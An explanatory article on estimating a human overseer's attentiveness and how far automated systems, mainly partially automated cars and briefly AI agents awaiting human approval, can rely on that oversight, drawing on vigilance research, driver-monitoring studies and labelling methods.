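# Estimating whether a human overseer is paying attention, and how far to rely on their oversight

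## What a system assumes when it relies on a human overseer

In human oversight of an automated system, a machine performs a task while a person, the overseer, watches for its faults and steps in when one occurs. Power stations, air traffic control, hospital monitoring and millions of cars use some version of this arrangement. Safety then depends on whether the overseer is paying attention, which the machine cannot observe directly. Engineers and psychologists therefore try to estimate attention from indirect signs and to work out how far a system should rely on a person whose attention is in doubt.

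A car may steer, accelerate and brake by itself on a motorway while relying on the person in the driver's seat to watch the road. At roadworks where old lane markings still show through, the software can follow the wrong line and let the car drift towards the barrier. A driver who notices the drift can correct the steering and prevent a crash, but if the driver is reading a message, the same software mistake ends with the car hitting the barrier.

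The law generally relies on the driver being attentive. According to *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the driver must constantly monitor the system, recognise at once when it reaches a limit, and react. The paper also expresses doubt that drivers can do this.

### The failure-rate formula

One line of arithmetic shows where the assumption sits:

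uncorrected failure rate = fault rate × (1 − catch probability)

The fault rate is how often the machine makes an error that would do harm if nobody corrected it. The catch probability is the chance that the overseer notices a given fault and corrects it in time. Koopman and Osyk (2019) use the same product in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers what a developer must show before testing unfinished vehicles among the public. They require the supervisor to notice the failure, respond promptly and manage it adequately.

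Suppose the car produces 10 faults in every 1,000 hours of driving. If the driver catches each fault with probability 0.99, then 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 faults go uncorrected per 1,000 hours, or one in 10,000 hours. If the probability is 0.90, then 10 × 0.10 = 1 fault goes uncorrected per 1,000 hours. Replacing the first driver with the second does as much harm as making the software ten times as faulty, even though both catch most faults.

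An average catch probability can also mislead. Suppose the driver catches 99 per cent of faults in the first half of each journey and 81 per cent in the second half, which averages to 90. If faults occur evenly over the journey, the average gives the correct rate of 1 failure per 1,000 hours. If they all occur in the second half, the rate is 10 × 0.19, or 1.9 per 1,000 hours. In general, the rate of uncorrected faults equals the average fault rate times the average probability of a miss, plus the covariance of the two over time. A designer who measures attention once, in a trial, and uses a single number assumes that the covariance is zero, which is a good reason to estimate attention while the system runs.

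### Attention during a long watch

The systematic study of long watches began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why British airborne radar observers missed more blips on their screens the longer they searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the observers were thoroughly trained and obviously motivated. In Mackworth's Clock Test, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and subjects had to report occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour and kept falling more gradually for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

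Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling subjects how well they were doing reduced or removed the decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that urging subjects to be especially attentive had no effect. An owner's manual that tells the driver to stay attentive at all times seems much more like this urging than like the interventions that helped.

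Researchers still dispute why the decrement happens. A watcher who misses a signal may have become worse at telling signals from background (a loss of sensitivity), may want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), or may have stopped taking in the display for a while (a lapse). In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity across a wide range of tasks. Thomson and colleagues later objected that when subjects make almost no false reports to begin with, a stricter criterion shows up in the statistics as a loss of sensitivity. When researchers re-analysed one large data set with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of a sensitivity loss. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but don't think they justify rejecting sensitivity losses altogether.

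The dispute matters in practice because a camera may detect a lapse if the driver's eyes wander or close, but a stricter criterion may not show in the eyes. The driver could be watching the road and see the car move towards the barrier, but wait a moment longer before believing it.

Theories of what causes the vigilance decrement also imply different remedies. *Overload* theories, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* sets out, hold that sustained watching is hard work and drains a limited stock of mental resources, which suggests lightening the overseer's task. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, stress the opposite danger, that a partially automated car on a monotonous highway gives the driver too little to do, which suggests adding to the task. Experiments on task complexity do not show which explanation is right. The National Academies chapter describes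 one in which watching three displays at once brought on the decrement from the first signal, and others in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decrement, though they missed signals throughout. In September 2026, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, in *Advances in vigilance research*, still described the decrement as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation as an open problem.

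The effect carries over to driving, at least in simulators. For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. Their detection rate fell steeply, their reactions slowed, and they rated the job as demanding and stressful. New Atlas reported that accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 per cent over 40 minutes in a later simulator study. The size of the decline may differ on real roads, because mistakes in a simulator can't kill anyone and experimenters presumably have to include far more hazards than a real motorway would present in 40 minutes to have enough to measure.

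### Complacency, and faults that become rare

Complacency is reduced checking by a person who has come to trust an automated system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes it to having several tasks at once, with the manual ones competing with the automated one for attention. This differs from the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found in subjects who had nothing else to do. A complacent overseer may be awake and busy with something useful. There is a case for checking less, since checking a machine again after 9,999 correct results takes attention that other work could use.

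In practice, it is hard to tell whether attention falls because people come to trust the automation or because they have been watching for a long time. Pat DeLucia, a co-author of the later simulator study, attributed the decline to people getting used to the car doing the driving, but an ordinary vigilance decrement over 40 minutes would look much the same. On real roads, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, had seven people act as safety drivers over 25 laps of a route in Sydney, and report that attention fell as the drivers grew more confident in the technology. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the group was small and the study measured whether drivers' heads pointed towards nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which doesn't show that the drivers noticed them.

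Trust grows as faults become rarer, and this leads to the least intuitive point in Koopman and Osyk. They argue that a supervisor finds it harder to keep a vehicle safe as the vehicle improves, because human performance changes with the fault rate, and does so in a nonlinear way. Some invented numbers show what can happen:

| Stage of development | Faults per 1,000 hours | Catch probability | Uncorrected failures per 1,000 hours |
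|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 100 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Improved version | 20 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Mature version | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Between the first two rows, the fault rate falls fivefold but the probability of a miss rises tenfold, so the improved version has twice as many uncorrected failures as the prototype. A lower fault rate makes the whole arrangement safer only if the probability of a miss rises by a smaller factor than the fault rate falls.

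Laboratory work supports the direction of the effect. People detect a larger share of signals when signals come more often, and the National Academies chapter adds that people who first practise with frequent signals do better even after signals become rare. One explanation in Klein and Feltmate is that observers expect too many signals at first, then lower their rate of reporting towards the true rate. The size of the effect in a car is much less certain, because the classic laboratory curves come from about 30 signals an hour, whereas a driver may go for weeks without a fault. The laboratory results still give a developer reason not to carry over a catch probability from last year's software. Koopman and Osyk accordingly want the safety argument for a road test to show that a human can supervise the vehicle's pattern of failures.

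### Attentiveness and its neighbours

From here on, "attentiveness" means the overseer's current readiness to notice a fault and respond correctly in the time available. Several other properties of an overseer are simpler to check, and a designer can easily mistake one of them for attentiveness.

The easiest assumption to check is that the overseer is present. In 2020 the United Nations adopted a regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) explain in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* that such a system must assess both whether the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and whether the driver is attentive. A driver can be present but inattentive, for example when belted in and watching a film.

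Alertness means being awake and quick to react. Luna and colleagues built a laboratory test, described by Klein and Feltmate, that scores fast reactions to a sudden stimulus separately from the detection of occasional critical events. A driver having a heated argument on the phone is alert but may have no idea what the car is doing.

An overseer can keep their skill for years and still lose attention in a second. A test driver with a decade of experience who looks down at a laptop will miss the car drifting towards a barrier.

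An overseer's authority to intervene depends more on how the work is set up than on the person. A front-seat passenger who watches the road closely may notice the car drifting before the driver does, but has no steering wheel. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls what the passenger lacks causal power, and gives the example of an overseer who only seems to have it because the stop button is broken. On the paper's account, an overseer also needs knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes attention), and an intention to do the job. If overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, the fault lies in the job, and replacing the person won't fix it.

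The probability that the overseer catches a problem depends on all of these together. Even if a designer could measure attentiveness perfectly, they would still have to establish by other means that the overseer knows what to do and has working controls.

### How much rests on the driver at levels 2, 3 and 4

The standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A person's attention is in question only at levels 2, 3 and 4, and the relevant detail here is the person's job at each.

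At level 2 the driver must constantly watch the road and the car and notice faults unprompted, so the formula applies the driver's catch probability to every fault. At level 3 the driver may stop watching but must remain receptive to a request from the car to take over, and must respond to it properly. This demands less of the driver, but it depends on the car detecting its own limits, because a fault it doesn't detect produces no request. At level 4 the car does not rely on the person for safety. It may still request help, but if nobody answers, it brings itself to a safe stop. Inattention then delays the journey, and a stop in a live motorway lane also carries some risk, so Calinescu and colleagues treat it as a last resort.

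Fridman (2018), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, thought these levels too blurred to guide engineers and proposed only two categories, shared autonomy and full autonomy. He argued that shared autonomy needs good perception of the road and exceptional sensing of the driver, while full autonomy needs exceptional perception of the road and good sensing of the driver. His division doesn't distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is waiting for a request to take over, a difference that matters greatly for measuring attention, but it does make sensing the driver's state an engineering requirement.

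### From signal to intervention

The same structure applies when a person approves the actions of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some agents pause before a consequential step, show the person what they propose to do, and wait for a yes or a no. Here a fault is a harmful proposal, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, and the catch probability is the chance that the reviewer recognises it and refuses. The agent can wait, so the reviewer can take a minute over a hard case. But a reviewer who has approved two hundred harmless proposals in a row is strongly tempted to approve the next one unread. The evidence about attention also differs. There is often no camera, so the system has only a record of what the reviewer opened, how long they took and what they decided.

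In both settings a system that takes the overseer's attention into account has to get from something it can measure to something it can do. The steps are these:

1. *Signal.* A camera records that the driver's eyes have been off the road for three seconds, or a log records that the reviewer approved a long change in one second.
2. *Estimate.* The attention estimator, the part of the system that interprets such signals, turns this one observation into a judgement or a probability.
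3. *Belief.* The system combines the new estimate with earlier ones into a current probability that the overseer is attentive, written *b*.
4. *Reliance decision.* Given *b*, the system settles how much of its safety may rest on the overseer catching faults for the next few seconds or the next few actions.
5. *Intervention.* The system carries on, alerts the overseer, or moves to a fallback, a mode that needs less from them, such as driving more slowly or sending the proposal to a second reviewer.

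Calinescu and colleagues designed a loop of this kind for cars. Sensors record the driver's eye movements, heart rate and sweating, along with data from the vehicle. A neural network predicts how soon and how well the driver would take over. The system then classes the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and a controller uses that class to choose alerts and a speed. Using a probability instead would distinguish a driver who is 55 per cent likely to be attentive from one who is 99 per cent likely, and the formula gives very different results for them.

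The estimator's worse error is false reassurance, which means classifying an inattentive overseer as attentive. The car then continues at full speed with nobody ready to correct it, and nothing in the car shows the problem until a fault occurs. The opposite error, a false alarm, causes an unnecessary warning or stop.

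## Deciding what counts as attentive

To build an attention estimator, developers record many stretches of supervision, label each one as attentive or inattentive, and train a program to predict the labels from a camera or other sensor. If they label a stretch as attentive whenever the driver's eyes are on the road, the program detects eyes on the road, even if the manufacturer calls it something else. Sensors can't record attentiveness directly, so every label is a substitute for it. Developers mainly use four: other people's ratings of video, the direction of the eyes, the condition an experimenter assigned, and the outcome when a fault occurred.

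### Labels that need no fault

Ratings take little time to collect and cover every moment. For *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness*, Deo and Trivedi (2018) filmed 11 drivers in a Tesla that steered itself on Californian freeways. Raters watched 260 half-minute clips and scored, on a scale of 1 to 5, how ready the driver was to take over during each two-second interval. Five people rated 20 of the clips and two people rated each of the others, so labelling more than two hours of video took just under five hours of viewing, not counting replays.

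The raters agreed better on the ups and downs than on the scores themselves. One rarely gave more than 3, while another mostly gave 3 to 5. Deo and Trivedi measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between clips. For a single rater's raw scores on the 20 shared clips it was 0.415, which is poor by the usual convention. Rescaling to remove differences in strictness raised it to 0.582, and averaging all five raters raised it to 0.874, which counts as good. The formula for an average of *k* raters is:

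reliability = clip variance / (clip variance + (rater variance + noise variance) / *k*)

Adding raters shrinks the second term in the denominator but doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters share. If all five mistake an upright posture for readiness, their ratings vary with posture from clip to clip, and this counts as clip variance and raises the reliability. These raters also saw the driver's body and feet but not the road ahead, so they couldn't judge whether the traffic needed more attention than the driver was giving it. Ratings are a sensible choice early in development and for things an onlooker can see, such as a driver picking up a phone, but they miss the driver who faces forward while thinking about something else.

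A gaze label replaces the rater's judgement with a measurement. It requires an eye tracker or a head-tracking camera, and its errors can affect some people more than others. *Adaptive automation* used a yes-or-no criterion, whether the participant was looking at a monitor, and reports that the tracker lost track of some drivers' eyes more than others'. In the Sydney study by Gerling Konrad and colleagues, which used head direction, a clustering algorithm sorted 25 cases into 15 with "regular" attention and 10 with "low" attention. An algorithm set to find two clusters will find two even if every driver is watching well, so "low" here means lower than the rest of the sample.

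It is also unclear what normal gaze looks like in a supervisor. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* found that people look further ahead when the car steers, so a standard taken from manual driving could misclassify them. Gaze is still the right label for a system that must react quickly when someone looks away, because a driver who isn't looking at the road probably won't see the car drift.

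The easiest way to label attention is by the condition the experimenter assigned. Deo and Trivedi describe several earlier distraction detectors whose developers counted a driver as distracted throughout any trial with a side task, and as undistracted throughout any trial without one. But people don't stay in the state an experimenter assigns them. In the first of three test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 30 drivers supervised a car for half an hour with no phone and no side task. A label based on the condition would mark all 30 as attentive, but all of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, 11 did so for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the car reached an obstacle. The label is still good enough for a first check, because an estimator that can't distinguish a driver who is texting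 from one with nothing else to do isn't worth developing further.

### Looking without noticing, and noticing without acting

The other two experiments by Victor and colleagues give the strongest reason not to treat gaze as attentiveness. Seventy-six drivers followed another car round a closed rural road at up to 70 km/h. Sixteen had read a manual on their duty to supervise, and the other 60 had been shown in training which obstacles the car would not detect. Reminders appeared if drivers looked away too long, and 30 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved round a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

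In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analyzed the video of the same 76 drivers second by second. The object came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, disappeared behind the lead car, and reappeared about 3 seconds before contact. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had the same training but didn't have to hold it. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel. The often repeated finding that people crashed with their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel therefore rests on about seven drivers. These cases show that such crashes happen, but there are too few to estimate how often.

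The crashes seem to have happened more because drivers expected the car to handle the obstacle than because they failed to notice it. Pipkorn and colleagues compared drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle with drivers who reported low trust. The two groups first showed surprise at about the same time, at medians of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. The high-trust drivers then steered at 1.1 seconds before it, and the low-trust drivers at 1.9 seconds. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, and crashing may have changed how they remembered it.

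*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found a similar pattern. Automation had only one isolated effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and that effect may be a statistical fluke. But drivers using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than in manual driving.

Research on radiologists provides evidence of a different failure, in which the person doesn't notice something at all. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the best-known experiment, by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), who asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, nor did any of 25 people without medical training. Eye tracking showed that more than half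 of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

The 83 per cent miss rate is not a good estimate of how often overseers miss faults, because a gorilla has nothing to do with finding nodules, whereas an overseer knows that faults are possible and is there to find them. Hults and colleagues add that the experimenters asked people three increasingly specific questions about what they saw but did not state which answers counted as noticing. The eye-tracking result does apply to oversight, because a fixation detector would have counted those radiologists as having seen the gorilla.

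Two other studies in the review come closer to an overseer's job. In one, 33 of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass, which was medically important but outside the area they were searching. In the other, nursing students monitored a simulated patient who was going into shock, and 26 of 40 looked at the relevant vital signs for at least a fifth of a second without dealing with the problem. Someone reviewing an AI agent's code could similarly check with care that a change works but not notice that a line they read sends data to the wrong place.

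The driving result transfers more directly, at least to level 2 cars, but the 28 per cent figure depends on the set-up. The drivers were Volvo employees on an empty track with test staff in the car, and some said afterwards that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. These conditions could have made them slower to act than they would be on a public road. The parallel in agent review is a reviewer who sees a risky command and assumes the agent has already checked it. But the reviewer has no three-second limit, so the late responses that caused many of the crashes matter less.

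Gaze still has some use as evidence of attention. Between 13.5 and 12 seconds before the obstacle, the drivers who went on to crash looked at the road about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the other drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the preceding half hour, which found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road. A driver's gaze over thirty minutes may therefore be better evidence than their gaze at a single moment.

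### Labels from outcomes

An outcome label records whether the overseer caught a fault in time, so it counts a failure to notice, misplaced trust and a slow response alike. It also has a mathematical advantage. A program trained to predict these successes and failures estimates the catch probability itself, which is what the failure-rate formula needs. A gaze estimator needs a further conversion:

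catch probability = P(eyes on road) × P(catch, given eyes on road) + P(eyes off road) × P(catch, given eyes off road)

Most of the danger is in the second factor, which a designer may assume is close to 1. For the earlier car with 10 faults per 1,000 hours, a catch probability of 0.99 left 0.1 failures uncorrected. If a driver whose eyes are always on the road catches only 72 per cent of faults, as on the test track, 2.8 go uncorrected. The designer can't determine from gaze labels alone which catch probability is right.

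One objection is that real faults are too rare. At 10 faults per 1,000 hours, collecting 1,000 outcomes would take 100,000 hours of driving, and more as the software improves. Each outcome is also weak evidence of whether the driver was paying attention at that moment, since an attentive driver can fail and a distracted one can look up just in time. Even with the 76 outcomes from the test track, the 95 per cent interval for the share of drivers who crash is roughly 19 to 39 per cent.

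Researchers therefore stage faults, which changes how people behave. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* used a series of 15-second simulator trials, which produce outcomes quickly but give participants good reason to expect a fault. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers had to brake for pictures of pedestrians that appeared every 20 to 100 seconds, far more often than faults occur on a motorway. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, the 15 subjects had fewer collisions in the last two scenarios, which repeated hazards they had already met. Hults and colleagues note that a test of whether someone notices the unexpected usually works only once per person, because afterwards the person watches for another surprise.

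But one surprise doesn't always put people on guard. Halfway through one of the test-track experiments, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 still ran into the rubbish bag.

An automatic safety system can also make the label unreliable. In the first test-track experiment, the car braked by itself two seconds before impact, and only one of 30 drivers had steered by then. In the later experiments, more than half of the low-trust drivers, all of whom avoided the obstacle, also waited until less than two seconds remained. Some of the 29 drivers who hadn't steered in the first experiment might therefore have acted in time, so their cases should be labelled "unknown" rather than counted as failures.

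These problems make outcome labels expensive, but they don't make the cheaper substitutes any better.

A developer can stage one surprise for each of many people and use the results to check an estimator trained on labels that are easy to collect. If the estimator is accurate, people should catch about nine in ten of the faults staged at moments it scored 0.9. Staging is easier when the work is text. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, hid either an out-of-place examination finding or a line from *Doctor Who* in one of four written radiology reports and measured whether physicians detected it. The misplaced finding is the better model for oversight because it resembles a fault that could really occur. Planted test items in agent review work the same way.

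### The same glance at two speeds

Whether a person is attentive enough depends on what they may have to do. Suppose an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead just as the driver looks down for 2 seconds. After looking up, the driver needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the problem and start steering, and the car needs another second to move clear, so avoiding the obstacle takes 4.5 seconds in total.

At 30 km/h the car takes 7.2 seconds to cover the 60 metres, so the driver has 2.7 seconds to spare. At 70 km/h it takes 3.1 seconds, and the car hits the obstacle. The longest safe glance is 4.7 seconds at 30 km/h and 0.6 seconds at 70 km/h, so a fixed rule allowing any glance under 2 seconds would be too strict at the lower speed and too lax at the higher one.

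What counts as attentive also depends on the kind of fault. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers reacted with surprise about two seconds earlier to an inflatable car than to a smaller rubbish bag. Having hands on the wheel made no difference to avoiding an obstacle, but the researchers think it could help when a car suddenly steers the wrong way. When someone reviews an AI agent's work, a five-second look may be enough for a corrected spelling mistake but far too little for a script that deletes records. For the script, it matters more whether the reviewer opened the files concerned.

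Calinescu and colleagues classify a driver as "attentive", the top level of their scale, only if the driver could respond in time to a takeover request even at the highest speed the system permits. They place a driver on the scale by combining the car's speed with the prediction from DeepTake, the system's neural network.

### How many levels to use

Two levels of attentiveness are enough if the system can do only two things. Gerling Konrad and colleagues use two levels, and Calinescu and colleagues use three. In the three-level scheme, the car stops if an inattentive driver doesn't recover within a set period (a British consultation proposed 15 seconds). It doesn't stop for a semi-attentive driver, so it has time to try alerts or a lower speed first.

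The driver in the example above needs 4.5 seconds, so they are not ready at 70 km/h. They would be ready at 48 km/h or less, because the car would then take at least 4.5 seconds to cover 60 metres. Adding a middle level lets the car slow down, whereas with two levels it must either carry on or stop.

Extra levels of attentiveness make the controller harder to design. Calinescu and colleagues count about 10^14 possible controllers for three levels with two alerts and two speeds, and the same formula gives about 17 million for two levels. Developers must also estimate how quickly people move between levels under each combination of alert and speed, and each added level leaves fewer examples for each estimate. A level is therefore worth adding only if it leads to a different action. If the data are labelled by whether the driver caught the fault, nobody needs to label the middle level, because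 the designer can later define "semi-attentive" as a range of catch probabilities.

### Twenty seconds under four definitions

In this invented example, a driver in an experiment supervises a car following a van at 70 km/h. The experimenter has set no side task. A rating of 3 or more counts as attentive.

| Seconds | What the driver does | Human rating | Eyes on road | Assigned condition | Outcome |
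|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Watches the van | 4, attentive | Attentive | Attentive | No label |
| 4–6 | Checks a mirror | 4, attentive | Inattentive | Attentive | No label |
| 6–10 | Reads a message on the centre screen | 2, inattentive | Inattentive | Attentive | No label |
| 10–17 | Watches the van | 4, attentive | Attentive | Attentive | No label |
| 17–20 | Sees a stopped car as the van swerves, waits for the brakes, steers too late | 4, attentive | Attentive | Attentive | Inattentive |

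The raters recognise the mirror check as part of watching traffic, but a simple gaze rule applied to the eye tracker's data would count it as inattention, as it would any look away from the road ahead. Both methods label the driver inattentive while he or she reads the message, but the assigned condition stays the same because the experimenter didn't ask the driver to read anything.

In the last three seconds, the first three labels all wrongly suggest that the driver is attentive. The driver looks ready, is looking at the stopped car and has no side task, but expects their own car to brake. Only the outcome label records the failure, and it gives no information about the first 17 seconds, when there was no fault to catch. If the van had swerved at second 6 instead, the driver would have been reading until impact, and the ratings, the gaze label and the outcome would all have agreed.

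To train an estimator on the outcome, the developer labels the signals that came before the fault, here a mostly forward gaze with one long look at the screen, with whether the driver steered in time. One such example would have little effect on the estimator. Trained on hundreds of drivers with similar signals, of whom 72 per cent steered in time, it would estimate a probability of about 0.72 that the driver catches the fault. An estimator trained on the gaze label would instead report, with near certainty, that the driver's eyes were on the road.

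## Judging attention from cameras and body sensors

The estimator has to predict the developer's chosen label from signals that a car can record. The usual source is a small infrared camera pointed at the driver's face. Research vehicles may add more cameras and a wristband that measures pulse and sweating. The United Nations regulation on lane keeping suggests blinking, eye closure and deliberate head or body movements as evidence of attention, though Calinescu and colleagues note that manufacturers may choose their own methods. Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) report in *Driver-Net* that European Union law requires a drowsiness and attention warning in every new vehicle made from 7 July 2024, and that a distraction warning becomes mandatory by 7 July 2026.

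### From an infrared image to a judgement

A lamp near the camera lights the driver's face with infrared, which the driver can't see, so the camera also works at night. Gerling Konrad and colleagues used infrared in their Sydney study partly because it helps software find the eyes behind sunglasses, although some lenses block infrared too. Strong sunlight can still wash out part of the face, and a raised hand or a cup can cover it. The designer has to decide how to treat frames in which the software finds no face. Discarding them may remove some of the clearest evidence of inattention, because the software also loses the face when a driver turns right round to the back seat.

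Next, a program marks landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the lids and the angles of the jaw. Developers train it on photographs of other people, and it tends to make larger errors on faces unlike those in the photographs. If most of those people had wide-open eyes, for example, the program may mark the lids of a naturally narrow eye as though the eye were half closed. Every later measurement depends on the landmarks, so these errors affect it too. Developers can reduce them by comparing drivers with their own appearance in the first few minutes of a journey instead of with an average face.

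Fitting the landmarks to a standard three-dimensional face gives the head pose, which is how far the head has turned left or right (yaw), tipped up or down (pitch) and tilted sideways (roll). This works even when the eyes are hidden, but people often move their eyes without moving their heads. Gerling Konrad and colleagues cite earlier research that drivers have to turn their heads only when their eyes would otherwise rotate more than 15 degrees. At 15 metres, 15 degrees is 4 metres to the side, so head pose alone can't distinguish a driver watching the car in front from one watching a pedestrian on the kerb.

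Gaze estimation adds the rotation of the eyes. Some trackers calculate it from the position of the pupil relative to the lamp's reflection on the eye. Deo and Trivedi instead gave a neural network a cropped picture of the eyes and had it choose among nine zones, including the road ahead, the mirrors and the driver's lap. Broad zones tolerate small errors, but the "forward" zone covers everything from the lane markings to a billboard. Reflections on glasses can hide the pupil, and a turned head can hide one eye altogether. Even a correct measurement can mislead. *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (2025) points out that current systems may class a proper check for other vehicles as distraction.

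The eyelid landmarks give a standard measure of drowsiness called PERCLOS (percentage of eyelid closure), which is the share of time, usually over a minute or more, in which the lids cover at least 80 per cent of the pupil. If a driver blinks 15 times in a minute and each blink covers the pupil for a tenth of a second, the total is 1.5 seconds and PERCLOS is 2.5 per cent. If the lids also droop shut four times for 2 seconds each, the total rises to 9.5 seconds and PERCLOS to about 16 per cent.

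Averaging PERCLOS over a minute makes it steady but slow to respond. A 3-second sleep raises it by only 5 percentage points, while a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in those 3 seconds. PERCLOS is also of little use for detecting distraction, since a driver who is wide awake and reading a phone may have normal eye closure. If the system misclassifies that driver's lowered lids as closed, it will flag the driver as drowsy rather than distracted.

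Cameras aimed at the hands and body help to show whether the driver could act, but their software needs training for the particular cabin. In *Looking at Hands in Autonomous Vehicles*, Yuen and Trivedi (2018) first tried a general-purpose program for locating people's joints. From their camera's unusual angle, it generally produced no output or confused left and right arms, and it gave low scores in harsh light. They retrained it on 8,500 pictures from their own drives, adding artificial patterns of light and shade, and report at least 95 per cent detection for that car and camera position. *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* (2025) also attributes failures outside the laboratory to changes in sensor placement, driver behaviour and lighting.

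Finally, a classifier combines the measurements over a window of time, because a blink can look like sleep in a single frame. Deo and Trivedi used two-second windows. On the five-point scale, their program's average error against the human ratings was 0.58 with gaze alone, 0.57 with hands alone, and 0.46 with both. Adding posture and feet reduced it only to 0.45. In one clip, a driver held a water bottle while watching the road. The program rated this driver too high when it used only gaze and too low when it used only hands, but came close to the human ratings when it used all the measurements. These results may overstate how useful the hands are, because the raters had no close view of the eyes.

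### Matching the driver's head to the street

Gerling Konrad and colleagues tried to avoid mistaking innocent glances for inattention by checking what the driver was facing. Cameras and a laser scanner on the car located vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side. The software compared their directions with the yaw of the driver's head. An object in a narrow central band counted as observed, and one just outside it counted as half observed. The researchers concentrated on a T-junction where the car turned into a busy street, and grouped the laps by the share of vehicles and pedestrians the driver had observed.

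In one lap that the software classed as regular attention, the driver observed 29 per cent of the vehicle detections and 75 per cent of the pedestrian ones. In a low-attention lap, the figures were 6 and 58 per cent. This difference is hard to interpret because the system had no map and gave parked cars the same weight as moving ones. A driver who ignored a row of parked cars to watch a crossing would score badly, and watching a cyclist 40 metres away would not count. The software also ignored pitch, so a driver looking down to read could count as observing whatever was straight ahead.

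The researchers did not check the two groups against an independent measure, such as ratings of the video or reactions to a staged hazard. Instead, they offer the pattern over time as validation. All seven drivers had regular attention on their first lap and five had at least one low lap later, as research on complacency would predict. This is some evidence that the measure responds to a real change, because if each driver's low laps had fallen at random among their laps, there would have been only about a 1 in 35 chance that every first lap was regular. But half of the ten low laps belong to a single driver, and people who have just learnt a junction may have good reason to look around less.

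### Three cameras in a simulator

Driver-Net omits the view of the street and adds more views of the driver. One camera faces the driver, one films the body from the passenger's side, and one films the hands from over the shoulder. Rezaei and Azarmi recorded 30 drivers in the Leeds simulator, which has a real Jaguar inside a moving dome, and selected 540 clips from each camera. Two experts judged from the recordings whether the driver was ready to take over at the end of each clip, about two seconds after a takeover request. One part of the network processes 1.6 seconds of raw video, another processes head angles, body posture and hand positions, and a final part combines their outputs.

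In five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data after training on the other four, the best version agreed with the experts 95.4 per cent of the time. (The 95.8 per cent in the paper's abstract matches the figure for precision, not accuracy.) The separate measurements did much worse in an earlier test. Body posture alone gave 71.1 per cent and hand position 69.3. Head angles gave 43.2, which is worse than tossing a coin, perhaps because many drivers who weren't ready were still facing forward.

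In that earlier test, even a high accuracy figure can mean little, because few of the test videos were labelled "ready". The experts gave that label to 654 of the 1,620 videos. The training set had 1,222 videos, of which 50.16 per cent, or 613, were ready. That leaves only 41 ready videos among the 398 in the test set, so a program that always answered "not ready" would have scored 89.7 per cent. The network's raw-video part scored less than that, at 88.0 per cent, as did its combined posture measurements, at 86.9. The full network scored 95.1. The cross-validation result is more convincing, since always answering "not ready" would score about 60 per cent on the whole dataset.

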